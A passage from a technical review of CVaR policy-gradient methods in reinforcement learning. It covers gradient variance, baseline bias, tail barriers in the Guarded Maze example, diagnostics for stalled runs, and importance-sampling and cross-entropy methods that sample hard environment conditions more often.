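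That zero is harmless in CVaR-UCBVI because the algorithm adds an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried. GCVaR has no such bonus, so a tail full of ties can leave it with no update. Ties therefore cause trouble because of the gradient method, not the CVaR objective.

The optimal rate applies only to very long runs. Chen's bound also has terms that grow like $1/\alpha$, which become negligible only when $K$ is well above $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. If we treat the Guarded Maze as 64 cells with 4 actions and 160 steps, this threshold is about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ episodes at $\alpha = 0.05$. The analysis also assumes a small set of discrete states and known reward distributions, so its constants barely apply to a neural network policy.

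GCVaR's variance has the same $1/\alpha$ factor as the lower bound, which applies to every method in the worst case. A better formula applied to the same ordinary episodes therefore can't remove this factor in general. Such a formula may do better in a task where ordinary episodes carry information about the rare ones. In driving, for example, a near miss indicates which manoeuvres could cause a collision. The bound also doesn't apply if we can control the simulator and make rare conditions common, so it doesn't conflict with Proposition 1.

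### Replacing the tail with a mean and a variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid the factor differently, by changing what the algorithm has to estimate. They study constraints on a cost $C$, so their bad tail is the high end, and their allowed violation probability $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $\alpha$. They show that the relative variances of a CVaR constraint's value and gradient are both of order $1/(\varepsilon N)$. The gradient result is the variance formula above divided by $g^2$.

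They also give a lower limit of $(1-\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon N)$ for the gradient, which holds for every policy. It follows from the formula because $m$ can never be smaller than $g^2$. With 400 episodes and a level of 0.01, the noise is at least half as large as the gradient, however similar the tail episodes are. (This assumes a known quantile.)

Their alternative uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost using only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

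$$P(C - \mu \ge \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

Suppose the cost may exceed a limit $\ell$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. Setting $\lambda = \ell - \mu$ and rearranging, it is enough that the mean is below the limit and that

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2.$$

Every episode with a non-zero cost helps estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If $f$ is the fraction of such episodes, the relative variance is of order $1/(fN)$, which doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With 400 episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a CVaR constraint uses about 8 episodes, while the Cantelli constraint uses all 400 if every episode has some cost. The Cantelli constraint loses this advantage when costs are so rare that $f \le \varepsilon$.

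Their measurements agree with this. They ran 30 random seeds on IcyLake, a 4 × 4 grid in which each visit to an icy tile costs 1. As $\varepsilon$ shrank, the relative variance of the CVaR constraint grew, while that of the Cantelli constraint stayed flat.

The Cantelli method is too cautious because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance, which rules out many policies that are safe enough. In an experiment with a simulated walking robot and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it exceeded the cost limit in 0.2% of episodes and had an average return of 81. A CVaR-constrained method had an average return of 123 but exceeded the limit in 3.8% of episodes.

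We think this is a good option for someone who needs a firm limit on the probability of a large cost and can give up some reward. It is a poor substitute for maximising CVaR, because variance also penalises unusually good episodes, and two policies with the same mean and variance can have very different tails.

### Why a baseline inside the tail adds bias

Subtracting a baseline is the usual remedy for noise in ordinary policy gradients, where any constant is safe. GCVaR already subtracts $q$, and this choice is not free. Suppose we keep the same tail episodes but subtract another constant $b$. The expected update becomes

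$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{R\le q}\,(R-b)\,S\right] = g + \frac{q-b}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{R \le q}\,S\right].$$

The last expectation is the rate at which the probability of falling below the fixed level $q$ changes with the parameters. The quantile moves so as to keep that probability equal to $\alpha$, so the rate must be $-f(q)\,\nabla q$, where $f$ is the density of returns. The bias is therefore

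$$\frac{b-q}{\alpha}\,f(q)\,\nabla q.$$

The bias does not shrink with more data, and it grows without limit as $b$ moves away from $q$. This explains Greenberg and colleagues' warning that the gradient can have unbounded bias unless the baseline is a consistent estimate of the quantile, meaning one that converges to it as the batch grows. In the normal-distribution example from the derivation of GCVaR, the naive rule amounts to $b = 0$. There $q = \theta$, $f(q) \approx 0.4$ and $\nabla q = 1$, so the formula gives a bias of about $-0.8\theta$, which is the term that reversed the sign.

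A baseline slightly above $q$ does little harm, because it pushes the quantile up. A baseline below $q$ pushes the quantile down, and the most natural choice, the mean return of the tail episodes, is always below $q$ unless those episodes all have the same return.

A one-decision version of the Guarded Maze shows how bad this can be. The policy takes the short path with probability 0.5 and the long path otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.05$, every tail episode took the short path and met a guard. The fees are exponentially distributed, so these episodes fall below the quantile by 32 points on average. GCVaR gives them an average weight of −32, which correctly makes the policy less likely to take the short path.

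Subtracting the tail mean instead makes the average weight of the tail episodes zero, because their deviations from that mean sum to zero. These episodes all made the same choice and so have the same score, which means their contributions cancel. The expected gradient is zero, even though switching to the long path would greatly improve the CVaR. Comparing bad episodes only with one another removes the information that they are all worse than the rest.

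### Subtracting a constant over all episodes

Subtracting the same constant from the GCVaR weight of every episode, including those with zero weight, adds a baseline without bias. Scores average to zero over all episodes, so the expected gradient doesn't change.

In the earlier batch of 20 with $\alpha = 0.2$, the weights before division by $N$ are −140, −80, −40 and 0 for the four tail episodes, and 0 for the other 16. Their average is −13, which is also the estimated CVaR of −17 minus the quantile of −4. Subtracting it gives the following weights:

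| Episodes | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Return −32 | −140 | −127 |
| Return −20 | −80 | −67 |
| Return −12 | −40 | −27 |
| Return −4 | 0 | +13 |
| The other 16 | 0 | +13 each |

The 16 successes now contribute, and the update makes their actions more likely. (The average includes each episode's own weight, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of 19/20. Averaging over the other 19 episodes instead avoids this.)

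The reduction in noise is small. If the size of an episode's score is unrelated to its weight, the variance depends on the mean squared weight, which falls from 1,380 to 1,211 in this batch, or by 12%. In general, the fraction removed is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[q-R \mid R \le q]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[(q-R)^2 \mid R \le q]},$$

which can't exceed $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the gain is at most 5%, and with exponential losses it is 2.5%. A baseline helps an ordinary policy gradient when the mean return is large compared with its spread. Here most weights are already zero, so there is little for a constant to remove.

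If the tail is flat, every weight is already zero, so subtracting the average weight as a baseline has no effect. Subtracting another constant, such as −13, would make the update non-zero, but all 20 episodes would then have a weight of +13. The update would be 13 times the average score, which is zero in expectation, so the policy would move at random.

### Learned value functions

A baseline can remove more noise if it depends on the state. In ordinary RL, this baseline is a *value function*, usually a second neural network, which predicts the remaining return from each state. An action then gets credit only for the difference between the actual and predicted return.

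The corresponding value function for CVaR predicts the final shortfall $(q-R)^+$ from the current state and the reward collected so far. At each step, we can subtract this prediction from the actual shortfall before multiplying by the score of that step's action. For a given $q$, the gradient stays unbiased as long as we subtract the prediction in every episode, including those that end above $q$, and the prediction doesn't depend on the action about to be taken.

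In the maze, an accurate value function would remove much of the noise that follows a large fee. It would predict the shortfall from the reward so far, so the steps after the fee would get weights close to zero instead of the full penalty. CVaR-UCBVI computes a function of the same kind in its planning step. Such a function is hard to learn with a neural network because only a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have any shortfall to learn from. If the tail is flat, there is again nothing to predict.

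Mead and colleagues use a simpler construction, *CVaR-PPO*, as one of their comparison methods. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO runs a batch of episodes and estimates an *advantage* $\hat A$ for each action, which is how much better things went than the value function predicted. It then updates the policy to increase

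$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that ran the episodes. The clip function limits $\rho$ to the range between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting that Mead and colleagues use, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. An action with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. This lets PPO reuse a batch for several updates without moving the policy too far.

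CVaR-PPO applies the same update and fits the value function using only the worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes. This credits actions for later rewards and adds a state-value baseline, both of which the plain estimator lacks. Clipping limits how much a single noisy batch can change the policy, which is useful when the tail contains only a few episodes.

However, a value function fitted on tail episodes introduces the same bias as a tail-mean baseline. It learns to predict tail outcomes, so the advantages compare tail episodes with one another. In the one-decision maze, an accurate value function would predict the average outcome of meeting a guard, and the expected gradient of the first update would be zero. Common PPO implementations also subtract the mean advantage from each batch, which has a similar effect when the batch contains only tail episodes.

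CVaR-PPO can still work. Its value function is never perfect, and when tail episodes contain different choices, comparing them can still show which choices were worse. Mead and colleagues report that it beats the plain estimator in some environments. But it no longer follows the CVaR gradient, even with unlimited data.

Rajeswaran and colleagues made a related choice in EPOpt, a 2017 method that trains on the worst episodes. It uses trust-region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Greenberg and colleagues cite EPOpt when they note that many such methods use heuristics that reduce variance but add bias. GCVaR's convergence guarantee doesn't necessarily extend to these methods.

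For a new implementation, we would start with the quantile baseline and enough tail episodes per batch, then add a shortfall value function trained on all episodes if the gradient is still too noisy. If a tail-only value function is already in place, we would test it by computing the plain GCVaR gradient on a few large batches and comparing its direction with that of the update. A cosine similarity that stays near or below zero as the batches grow indicates bias, which more episodes would not remove.

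## Recognising when training ignores successful episodes

A GCVaR run can stall even though many of its episodes succeed. This happens when the successful episodes lie above the quantile, so the gradient excludes them, and the episodes at or below the quantile all have the same return, so their weights are zero.

Greenberg and colleagues coined the term *blindness to success*, and their formal definition describes a run that has stopped learning. Luo and Delage use the term only for ignoring successful episodes, and treat the zero gradient as another limitation. Mead and colleagues treat the two problems as related but separate, and expect both to occur mainly early in training. We use the narrower meaning because the two problems have different consequences.

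### Successes outside the tail slow learning down

Suppose a policy picks one of three routes with equal probability, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Route A returns between −60 and −40, route B returns between −35 and −29, and route C always returns 10. At first, every tail episode takes route A, so the updates make A less likely, and B and C gain equally. Once A accounts for fewer than 10% of episodes, B episodes enter the tail and the updates make B less likely too. The policy ends up taking route C almost every time, although every C episode had zero weight in the updates.

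So a policy can find a good strategy just by abandoning bad ones, but this takes time. Each bad route has to become rare before the next one enters the tail, and a task with many steps has far more than two ways to fail. GCVaR discards the high-return episodes in the batch, including those that could shorten the search. Mead and colleagues point out that some high returns are luck, but others come from better actions, especially early on.

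Luo and Delage's pendulum task seems to be a case of this. A cart balances a pole for up to 300 steps and earns 1 point per step. Beyond a certain position, each reward also includes noise with mean zero and standard deviation 10. With $\alpha = 0.2$, GCVaR learned more slowly than the other methods they tested, but it learned to stay out of the noisy region. An untrained policy drops the pole at different times in different episodes, so the worst returns differ and the gradient doesn't vanish.

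We give little weight to one result that might suggest blindness alone can stop learning. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, GCVaR failed to train two simulated walking robots, which stayed close to where they started. Their rewards depend on the distance covered, so exact ties are an unlikely explanation. However, Luo and Delage later dropped both tasks because policies could get high returns while wandering near the start, which makes it hard to say what risk-averse behaviour would look like there.

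### A flat tail stops it

If route B in the example always returned −32 instead, the updates would still remove route A. Every tail episode would then take route B and have a return equal to the quantile, so every weight would be zero. The policy would stop changing and its CVaR would stay at −32, even though half of the episodes return 10.

Greenberg and colleagues call this stretch of equal returns a *tail barrier*. A policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the worst $\beta$ fraction of its episodes all have the same return, so that its return quantiles at all levels from 0 to $\beta$ are equal. The stalled policy has a 0.5-tail barrier.

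When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, both the true gradient and its estimate are zero. Lowering the probability of route B from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves the CVaR at −32. The CVaR rises only once B's probability falls below 0.1, so the policy has to succeed in more than 90% of episodes before further success improves the objective. Pass/fail grading, which is common in language model training, is an extreme case because it allows only two returns.

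*On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* had already described such a plateau in a task with a single choice. One option costs 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and the other always costs 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR cost is 1 whenever at least 10% of episodes cost 1, which happens if the policy picks the first option at least 12.5% of the time. The gradient is zero throughout this range, so a starting probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 lands on the plateau seven times out of eight. The second option is better both on average and in the tail, so a plateau doesn't require a conflict between the two objectives.

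### How likely a run is to escape

Sampling noise can occasionally move a policy off the plateau. If a batch contains very few barrier episodes, the estimated quantile is above the barrier. Any barrier episodes in the batch then get negative weights, and the update pushes the policy away from them.

Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability of this in their Theorem 1. Suppose the policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier with $\beta > \alpha$, and each batch has $N$ episodes. The probability that the estimated quantile rises above the barrier at least once in the next $n$ updates is at most

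$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

The proof starts with a single batch, where the estimated quantile exceeds the barrier only if fewer than $\alpha N$ episodes are at the barrier. The expected number is $\beta N$. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities strays far from its expected value, shows that such a shortfall has probability at most $e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. If there is no shortfall, the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch has the same small chance of a shortfall. Summing this bound over $n$ updates gives the factor $n$.

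In the paper's example, $n = 10^6$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $N = 400$. The exponent is $-2 \times 400 \times 0.2^2 = -32$, and $10^6 \times e^{-32}$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. Training would escape only if a batch had at most 19 barrier episodes, when the expected number is 100.

The bound is very loose, since one can calculate the probability for a single batch exactly from the binomial distribution. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

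| Episodes per batch | Barrier episodes expected | Most that allow an escape | Theorem's bound per update | Exact probability per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.04 | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 400 | 100 | 19 | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | $2 \times 10^{-27}$ |

Because the true quantile is at the barrier, only noise in the quantile estimate can produce an update. Larger batches reduce that noise, so they make escape less likely.

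Using small batches doesn't reliably let a policy escape the barrier either. With 20 episodes per batch and $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy with a 25% barrier escapes about once in 40 updates. With a 90% barrier, the probability of escape per update is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a policy that already has a barrier, so it doesn't show how often training leads to one. It also defines escape as a single batch with a high enough quantile. One update will rarely shrink a wide barrier below $\alpha$, so recovery is even less likely than escape.

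The definition of a barrier is strict, since a single possible return below the barrier breaks it. In the maze, an occasional episode with a large guard fee does this. The gradient is then non-zero, but it comes entirely from that episode and pushes the policy away from the guard. It doesn't discourage wandering, so the run can stay stuck even though the theorem doesn't apply.

Nearly flat tails also fall outside the theorem. Suppose half of the episodes return −32 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the rest succeed, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The tail episodes lie only about 0.005 points below the quantile on average, compared with 32 points for episodes that pay the guard. The weights are tiny but never positive, so on average they push the policy away from failing. This push is negligible with ordinary gradient steps, but an optimiser that rescales small gradients might amplify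 it enough to matter. The smooth noise that Tamar and colleagues suggested would then be more useful than it first appears. We don't know of anyone who has tested this.

Finally, the proof assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. This isn't true of Adam, the optimiser that Greenberg and colleagues used. Adam updates the parameters using a running average of past gradients, called momentum, so the policy keeps changing for a while after the gradient reaches zero. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting more randomly, would also keep changing the policy.

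### GCVaR in the Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues trained GCVaR in the maze for 250 updates. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long path. GCVaR learned to avoid the short path, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. None of the long-path episodes was ever among the worst 5%.

After about ten updates, every episode in the worst 5% of most batches reached neither the target nor the guard and had a return of exactly −32. By the 30th batch, around 90% of all episodes were like this. The final policy scored −32 in testing, both on average and in the tail.

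Wandering fills the tail early, as the round figures we used earlier for the maze show. A six-step trip along the short path returns less than −32, the return from wandering, only if the fee is above 42 points. This happens in about 27% of crossings with a guard, or 5.4% of all short-path episodes. If the policy takes the short path 90% of the time and wanders the other 10%, fewer than 5% of all returns are below −32, so the quantile is already −32. After that, only short-path episodes with large fees have non-zero weights. They push the policy off the short path, and no episode pushes it away from wandering.

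Momentum didn't make the run succeed. Greenberg and colleagues attribute most of the policy's changes after the tenth update to momentum left over from earlier gradients, which had encouraged wandering. This fits the decline of the long path, which fell from as much as 50% of episodes to no more than about 10% while most batches had a zero gradient.

They also use Theorem 1 to rule out a larger batch. With $\beta = 0.9$ and 400 episodes per batch, the theorem's bound for all 250 updates together is already below $10^{-248}$.

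Starting from a policy trained with the ordinary policy gradient (a warm start) fails for another reason. That policy takes the short path almost every time. When GCVaR then makes the short path less likely, the other actions gain probability in proportion to what they already have, so a long route that the policy has stopped trying gains almost none. Greenberg and colleagues base this claim on a run that started risk-neutral and gradually became more risk-averse. By the time the long path was needed, it no longer appeared in the batches.

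Warm starts can work in other tasks. Tamar and colleagues used one in Tetris, where safer play was a modest change to what the policy already did. In the maze, the safe route requires a different choice near the start of the episode, then many correct steps before it brings any benefit.

Other researchers have reproduced the failure. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* used a 6 × 6 maze with $\alpha = 0.1$, 50 episodes per batch and plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The gradient was zero most of the time across ten random seeds. Luo and Delage found that GCVaR also failed in a similar maze with 20 episodes per batch.

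### Whether distributional methods have the same weakness

*Distributional RL* looks like a natural way around the problem. For each state and action, it learns the whole distribution of future returns, often as a list of quantiles, and it can use every episode to do so. One can then choose the action whose distribution has the best CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues tried three versions of QR-DQN, a widely used distributional method, in the Guarded Maze:

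| Method | Mean return | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, risk-neutral | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, choosing by CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, choosing by CVaR during and after training | −32 | −32 |

Their own algorithm, CeSoR, reached a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −7, so the task is learnable.

Choosing actions by CVaR only after training doesn't work because the learned distributions are accurate only if the policy keeps behaving as it did in training. Choosing actions by CVaR during training as well avoids this inconsistency, but that version ended with the same scores as GCVaR. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that blindness to success is a general problem in risk-averse RL, because these methods are also guided by the lowest returns rather than the hardest conditions.

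We think the table shows the same failure but doesn't establish that it has the same cause. QR-DQN has no batch quantile that sets the weights to zero. One step from the target, moving towards it has a clearly better tail than staying away, and QR-DQN can pass this difference back to earlier states. The failure could instead come from poor exploration, or from the mismatch described earlier between choosing the best CVaR at each step and maximising CVaR over whole episodes.

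Later work emphasises the objective more. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* tested two distributional methods, one that chooses actions by CVaR at each step and one by Lim and Malik that also tracks the reward so far. Neither learned a reasonable policy in a lunar landing task, and neither generally worked well in three robot tasks. The paper attributes these results to both methods optimising an objective other than CVaR whose behaviour is poorly understood.

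Distributional methods can suffer from sparse rewards even when they have the right objective. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), a newer method designed for static risk inherits this problem from an older formulation in which all the reward arrives at the end of the episode.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) provides the best evidence that the weakness isn't inherent. It proves that distributional dynamic programming can get arbitrarily close to the best CVaR from almost any starting estimates. The method adds a running total to the state and searches over a grid of starting values for that total. These values play the role of the threshold $y$ in the maximum form of CVaR.

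The grid matters because GCVaR always uses the current quantile as its threshold. In the stalled maze, that quantile is −32, and no episode falls short of it. With a threshold of 2, a wandering episode falls short by 34 points and a typical long-path episode doesn't fall short at all, so the two score differently. But dynamic programming works from a model of the environment, so the result doesn't guarantee that a neural network learning from sampled episodes would find the long path.

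### What to log

A stalled run is easy to misread from its CVaR curve alone, because a flat curve can also mean that the policy never succeeds or that it has nothing left to learn. A few extra measurements separate the cases:

| Measurement | Successes ignored, varied tail | Successes ignored, flat tail | No successes yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct returns as a share of tail episodes | Near 1 | Near 0 | Either |
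| Gradient norm | Non-zero | Zero in most batches | Either |
| Strategies in the whole batch | Some successes | Some successes, perhaps many | Only failures |
| Strategies in the tail | Failures that change over time | One kind of failure | Only failures |
| Estimated CVaR | Rises slowly | Stuck at one value | Low |

The first measurement is the number of distinct returns in the tail divided by the number of tail episodes. A completely flat tail of 20 episodes gives 0.05. Rounding the returns first keeps equal returns from being counted as distinct, since adding the same rewards in a different order can produce tiny differences. Greenberg and colleagues tracked a similar quantity, the share of the batch with returns strictly below the quantile. It should be just under $\alpha$, and in the maze it fell to zero after the tenth update. If rewards are continuous, we would also log the gap between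 the quantile and the tail mean, divided by the standard deviation of all returns. A value near zero indicates a nearly flat tail.

The gradient norm should be recorded before the optimiser processes the gradient and before any entropy bonus is added, because momentum or the bonus can hide the fact that the CVaR gradient has vanished.

A simple rule can label each episode by strategy. In the maze, the rule could be whether the episode reached the target and whether it crossed the guarded zone. Comparing each label's share of the batch with its share of the total gradient weight reveals when the gradient is non-zero but comes entirely from a few guard fees. The labels need to be applied to training episodes, where the policy samples its actions, because test episodes that always take the most likely action may contain no successes even when training batches do.

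Two of these signs can appear in a healthy run. Successful episodes should rarely be in the tail, so their absence is a concern only if the CVaR has also stopped improving. A flat tail is fine if its value is close to the best return the task allows, because the policy has little left to gain. If the tail is flat at a poor value while other episodes do much better, waiting is unlikely to help. Even when only 10% of episodes are at the barrier, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping on any one update is about 1 in 10,000.

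## Sampling hard environment conditions more often

An ordinary batch contains few tail episodes. If the environment is a simulator, the trainer can get more of them by making guards, emergency braking or surges in demand more common than they really are. The trainer then has to weight the episodes to correct for this change, because the goal is still to perform well in the tail under the original conditions.

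### Weighting the episodes

An episode's *importance weight* is its probability in the original environment, $f(\tau)$, divided by its probability in the changed one, $g(\tau)$. With these weights, episodes from the changed environment give the right average for the original:

$$\mathbb{E}_f[H(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_g\left[w(\tau)\,H(\tau)\right], \qquad w(\tau) = \frac{f(\tau)}{g(\tau)}.$$

An episode that has become four times as common counts for a quarter as much. The identity holds for any quantity $H$, as long as every episode that can occur in the original environment can still occur in the changed one. Applying it to GCVaR puts a weight on each term:

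$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\mathbf{1}_{R_i \le \hat q}\,(R_i - \hat q)\,S_i.$$

The quantile needs the weights too, since the worst 5% of a deliberately difficult batch is far worse than the worst 5% of ordinary episodes. Tamar and colleagues sort the episodes from worst to best and add up $w_i/N$ until the total reaches $\alpha$. The return at that point is the estimated quantile. (Their algorithm listing leaves out the division by $N$, which would put the quantile far too low, but the formula it implements includes it.)

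### Pessimistic transitions

Tamar and colleagues also proposed a way to produce bad episodes. They use a value function $\tilde V(s)$ to make the simulator favour transitions to states with low predicted returns:

$$\hat f(s' \mid s, a) \propto f(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{-\omega \tilde V(s')}.$$

At $\omega = 0$ the environment is unchanged, and a larger $\omega$ makes it harder. The idea reverses the usual rule of choosing actions that lead to high-value states.

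An episode's weight is now a product with one factor per step, which can make the gradient very noisy when episodes are long. Suppose each step leads to one of two equally likely states, with values 0 and 10. With $\omega = 0.1$, the worse state's probability rises to 0.73, so a step to it contributes a factor of 0.68 and a step to the better state contributes 1.86. The mean squared weight, which would be 1 if the probabilities were unchanged, is 1.27 after one step, 11 after ten and about 27 billion after a hundred. With $\omega = 0.01$, it is only 1.3 after a hundred steps. Tail episodes tend to have small weights, so the CVaR gradient is less noisy than one would expect from these figures, but long episodes still allow only a slight change to the probabilities at each step.

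Tamar and colleagues choose $\omega$ by running ordinary episodes and finding the value that minimises an estimate of the gradient's variance. They tested the method on Tetris with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 200 games per batch, using the softmax policy's preferences as a rough value function. The method converged more than twice as fast as GCVaR without importance sampling, but that was a weak baseline because only one game per batch had a non-zero weight.

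Greenberg and colleagues call this method a heuristic with no systematic way to set the level of pessimism. That seems a little harsh, because minimising the estimated variance is a systematic rule. In the Tetris test, however, the episodes used to choose $\omega$ came only from the initial policy, and the best $\omega$ may change as the policy learns. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* also gives importance-sampling variants of its algorithms.

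### Adaptive sampling in finance

Researchers in finance had already built samplers that adapt during a simulation. Bardou, Frikha and Pagès (2008), in *Computing VaR and CVaR using Stochastic Approximation and Adaptive Unconstrained Importance Sampling*, estimated the tail losses of energy and option portfolios. Their method shifts the mean of the random market movements towards values that cause large losses, and updates the shift along with running estimates of VaR and CVaR.

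They found that such a sampler can get stuck at the start, because it learns only from losses beyond the current threshold, and these are rare until it has learned where to find them. They solved this by starting with an easier target. In the convention used here, they set the risk level to 0.5 for the first third of a warm-up of about 15,000 steps, to 0.2 for the second third, and to the target for the rest.

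The next table shows the factor by which the variance of the CVaR estimate fell in three of their portfolios after 500,000 steps. The last column gives $1/\alpha$, the minimum reduction that perfect tail sampling would achieve.

| Risk level | One option (1 random variable) | Options on five assets (5) | Power plant (60) | $1/\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 17 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 118 | 28 | 19 | 100 |
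| 0.005 | 184 | 37 | 29 | 200 |

The gains are large and grow as the tail gets rarer, but they are much smaller for the portfolios with more random variables, where a simple shift probably describes the tail less well. The portfolios also differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of dimension.

Importance sampling can also increase the variance. Bardou and colleagues cite examples by Glasserman and Wang in which a plausible choice of sampler makes the variance infinite. In the maze, the guard fee is exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. If a sampler reduced that mean to 16 or less, large fees would be so rare, and their weights so large, that the weights would also have infinite variance.

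A sampler for RL also has to follow a moving target, because the returns change with every policy update.

### Separating the conditions from the policy

Greenberg and colleagues treat some of the environment's randomness as a *context*, $C$, which describes the conditions of an episode, so they don't have to change every transition. The trainer draws the context from a distribution $D_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, whose original values are $\phi_0$.

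| Task | Context | Parameters the trainer controls | Original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | Whether a guard is present, and the fee | Guard probability and mean fee | 0.2 and 32 |
| Driving | The leader's 20 manoeuvres | Probabilities of driving straight, accelerating, decelerating, changing lane and braking hard | 0.35, 0.3, 0.248, 0.1 and 0.002 |
| Server allocation | Number of demand surges | Surge probability per second | One surge every three days on average |

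The policy never observes $\phi$. It can react to events, such as the leader slowing down, but it isn't told that the trainer has made hard braking more common. The sampler isn't given the meaning of the parameters, so it has to learn from the returns that guards are bad and that higher fees are worse.

The probability of a context and an episode together is $D_\phi(C)\,P_C(\tau)$, where $P_C(\tau)$ covers the policy's choices and any remaining randomness. Changing $\phi$ leaves $P_C(\tau)$ alone, so it cancels in the importance weight:

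$$w = \frac{D_{\phi_0}(C)}{D_\phi(C)}.$$

In the maze, the weight therefore depends on only two quantities, even if the episode lasts 160 steps. In the driving task, it is a product of 20 factors, one per manoeuvre, so multiplying weights is still a problem, but a milder one.

### The cross-entropy update

The ideal sampler would produce contexts and episodes exactly as they occur in the tail. Their distribution there is

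$$P_{\text{tail}}(C,\tau) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}_{R(\tau)\le q}\,D_{\phi_0}(C)\,P_C(\tau).$$

The *cross-entropy method* looks for the parameters $\phi'$ that bring the sampler closest to this distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to contexts that have positive probability under $P$, so a good fit has to cover every kind of context in the tail.

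With $P = P_{\text{tail}}$ and $Q = D_{\phi'}(C)P_C(\tau)$, the only term that depends on $\phi'$ is $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{tail}}[\log D_{\phi'}(C)]$. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as fitting $D_{\phi'}$ to the contexts of tail episodes by maximum likelihood. The batch comes from the current sampler, so the fit needs importance weights:

$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\phi'} \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}_{R_i \le q}\,\log D_{\phi'}(C_i).$$

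For simple families, the solution is a weighted average. Let $C_i$ be 1 if episode $i$ has a guard and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the guard probability. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$p = \frac{\sum_{\text{bad}} w_i C_i}{\sum_{\text{bad}} w_i},$$

which is the weighted share of bad episodes with a guard. The new mean fee is likewise a weighted average of fees, and a normal distribution would get the weighted mean and variance of the bad contexts.

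Suppose the first 100 episodes have the original guard probability of 0.2, and 15 of the worst 20 have a guard. All the weights are 1, so the new probability is 15/20 = 0.75. The next batch of 100 then looks like this on average:

| Context | Episodes | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 75 | 0.2 / 0.75 = 0.27 | 20 |
| No guard | 25 | 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 | 80 |

The weights add up to the original 20% and 80%, and they also affect the next update. If 19 of the worst 20 episodes in this batch have a guard, the new probability of a guard is 0.61, compared with 0.95 without the weights, because the one episode without a guard counts as much as 12 with one.

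If all 20 have a guard, the new probability is 1, whatever the weights. Every later batch would then contain only guarded episodes, so the probability would stay at 1. Weighting can't correct for the missing unguarded episodes, because their weight would be 0.8 divided by zero.

This becomes harmful once the policy changes. Suppose it learns to take the long path, which returns 2, but gets lost and returns −32 in 4% of episodes, with or without a guard. Its 5% CVaR is −25. With guards in every episode, each weight is 0.2, so lost episodes count as 0.8% of the total instead of 4%. The weighted CVaR estimate is then −3.4, and the gradient leaves out most of the remaining problem.

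### The settings that keep the sampler stable

Greenberg and colleagues change the standard method in several ways to deal with failures like this. First, they draw 20% of each batch from the original distribution. With 400 episodes per batch, that is 80 *reference episodes*, about 64 of them without a guard, so the sampler can still detect that the dangerous conditions have changed. They raise the share to 50% in the server task.

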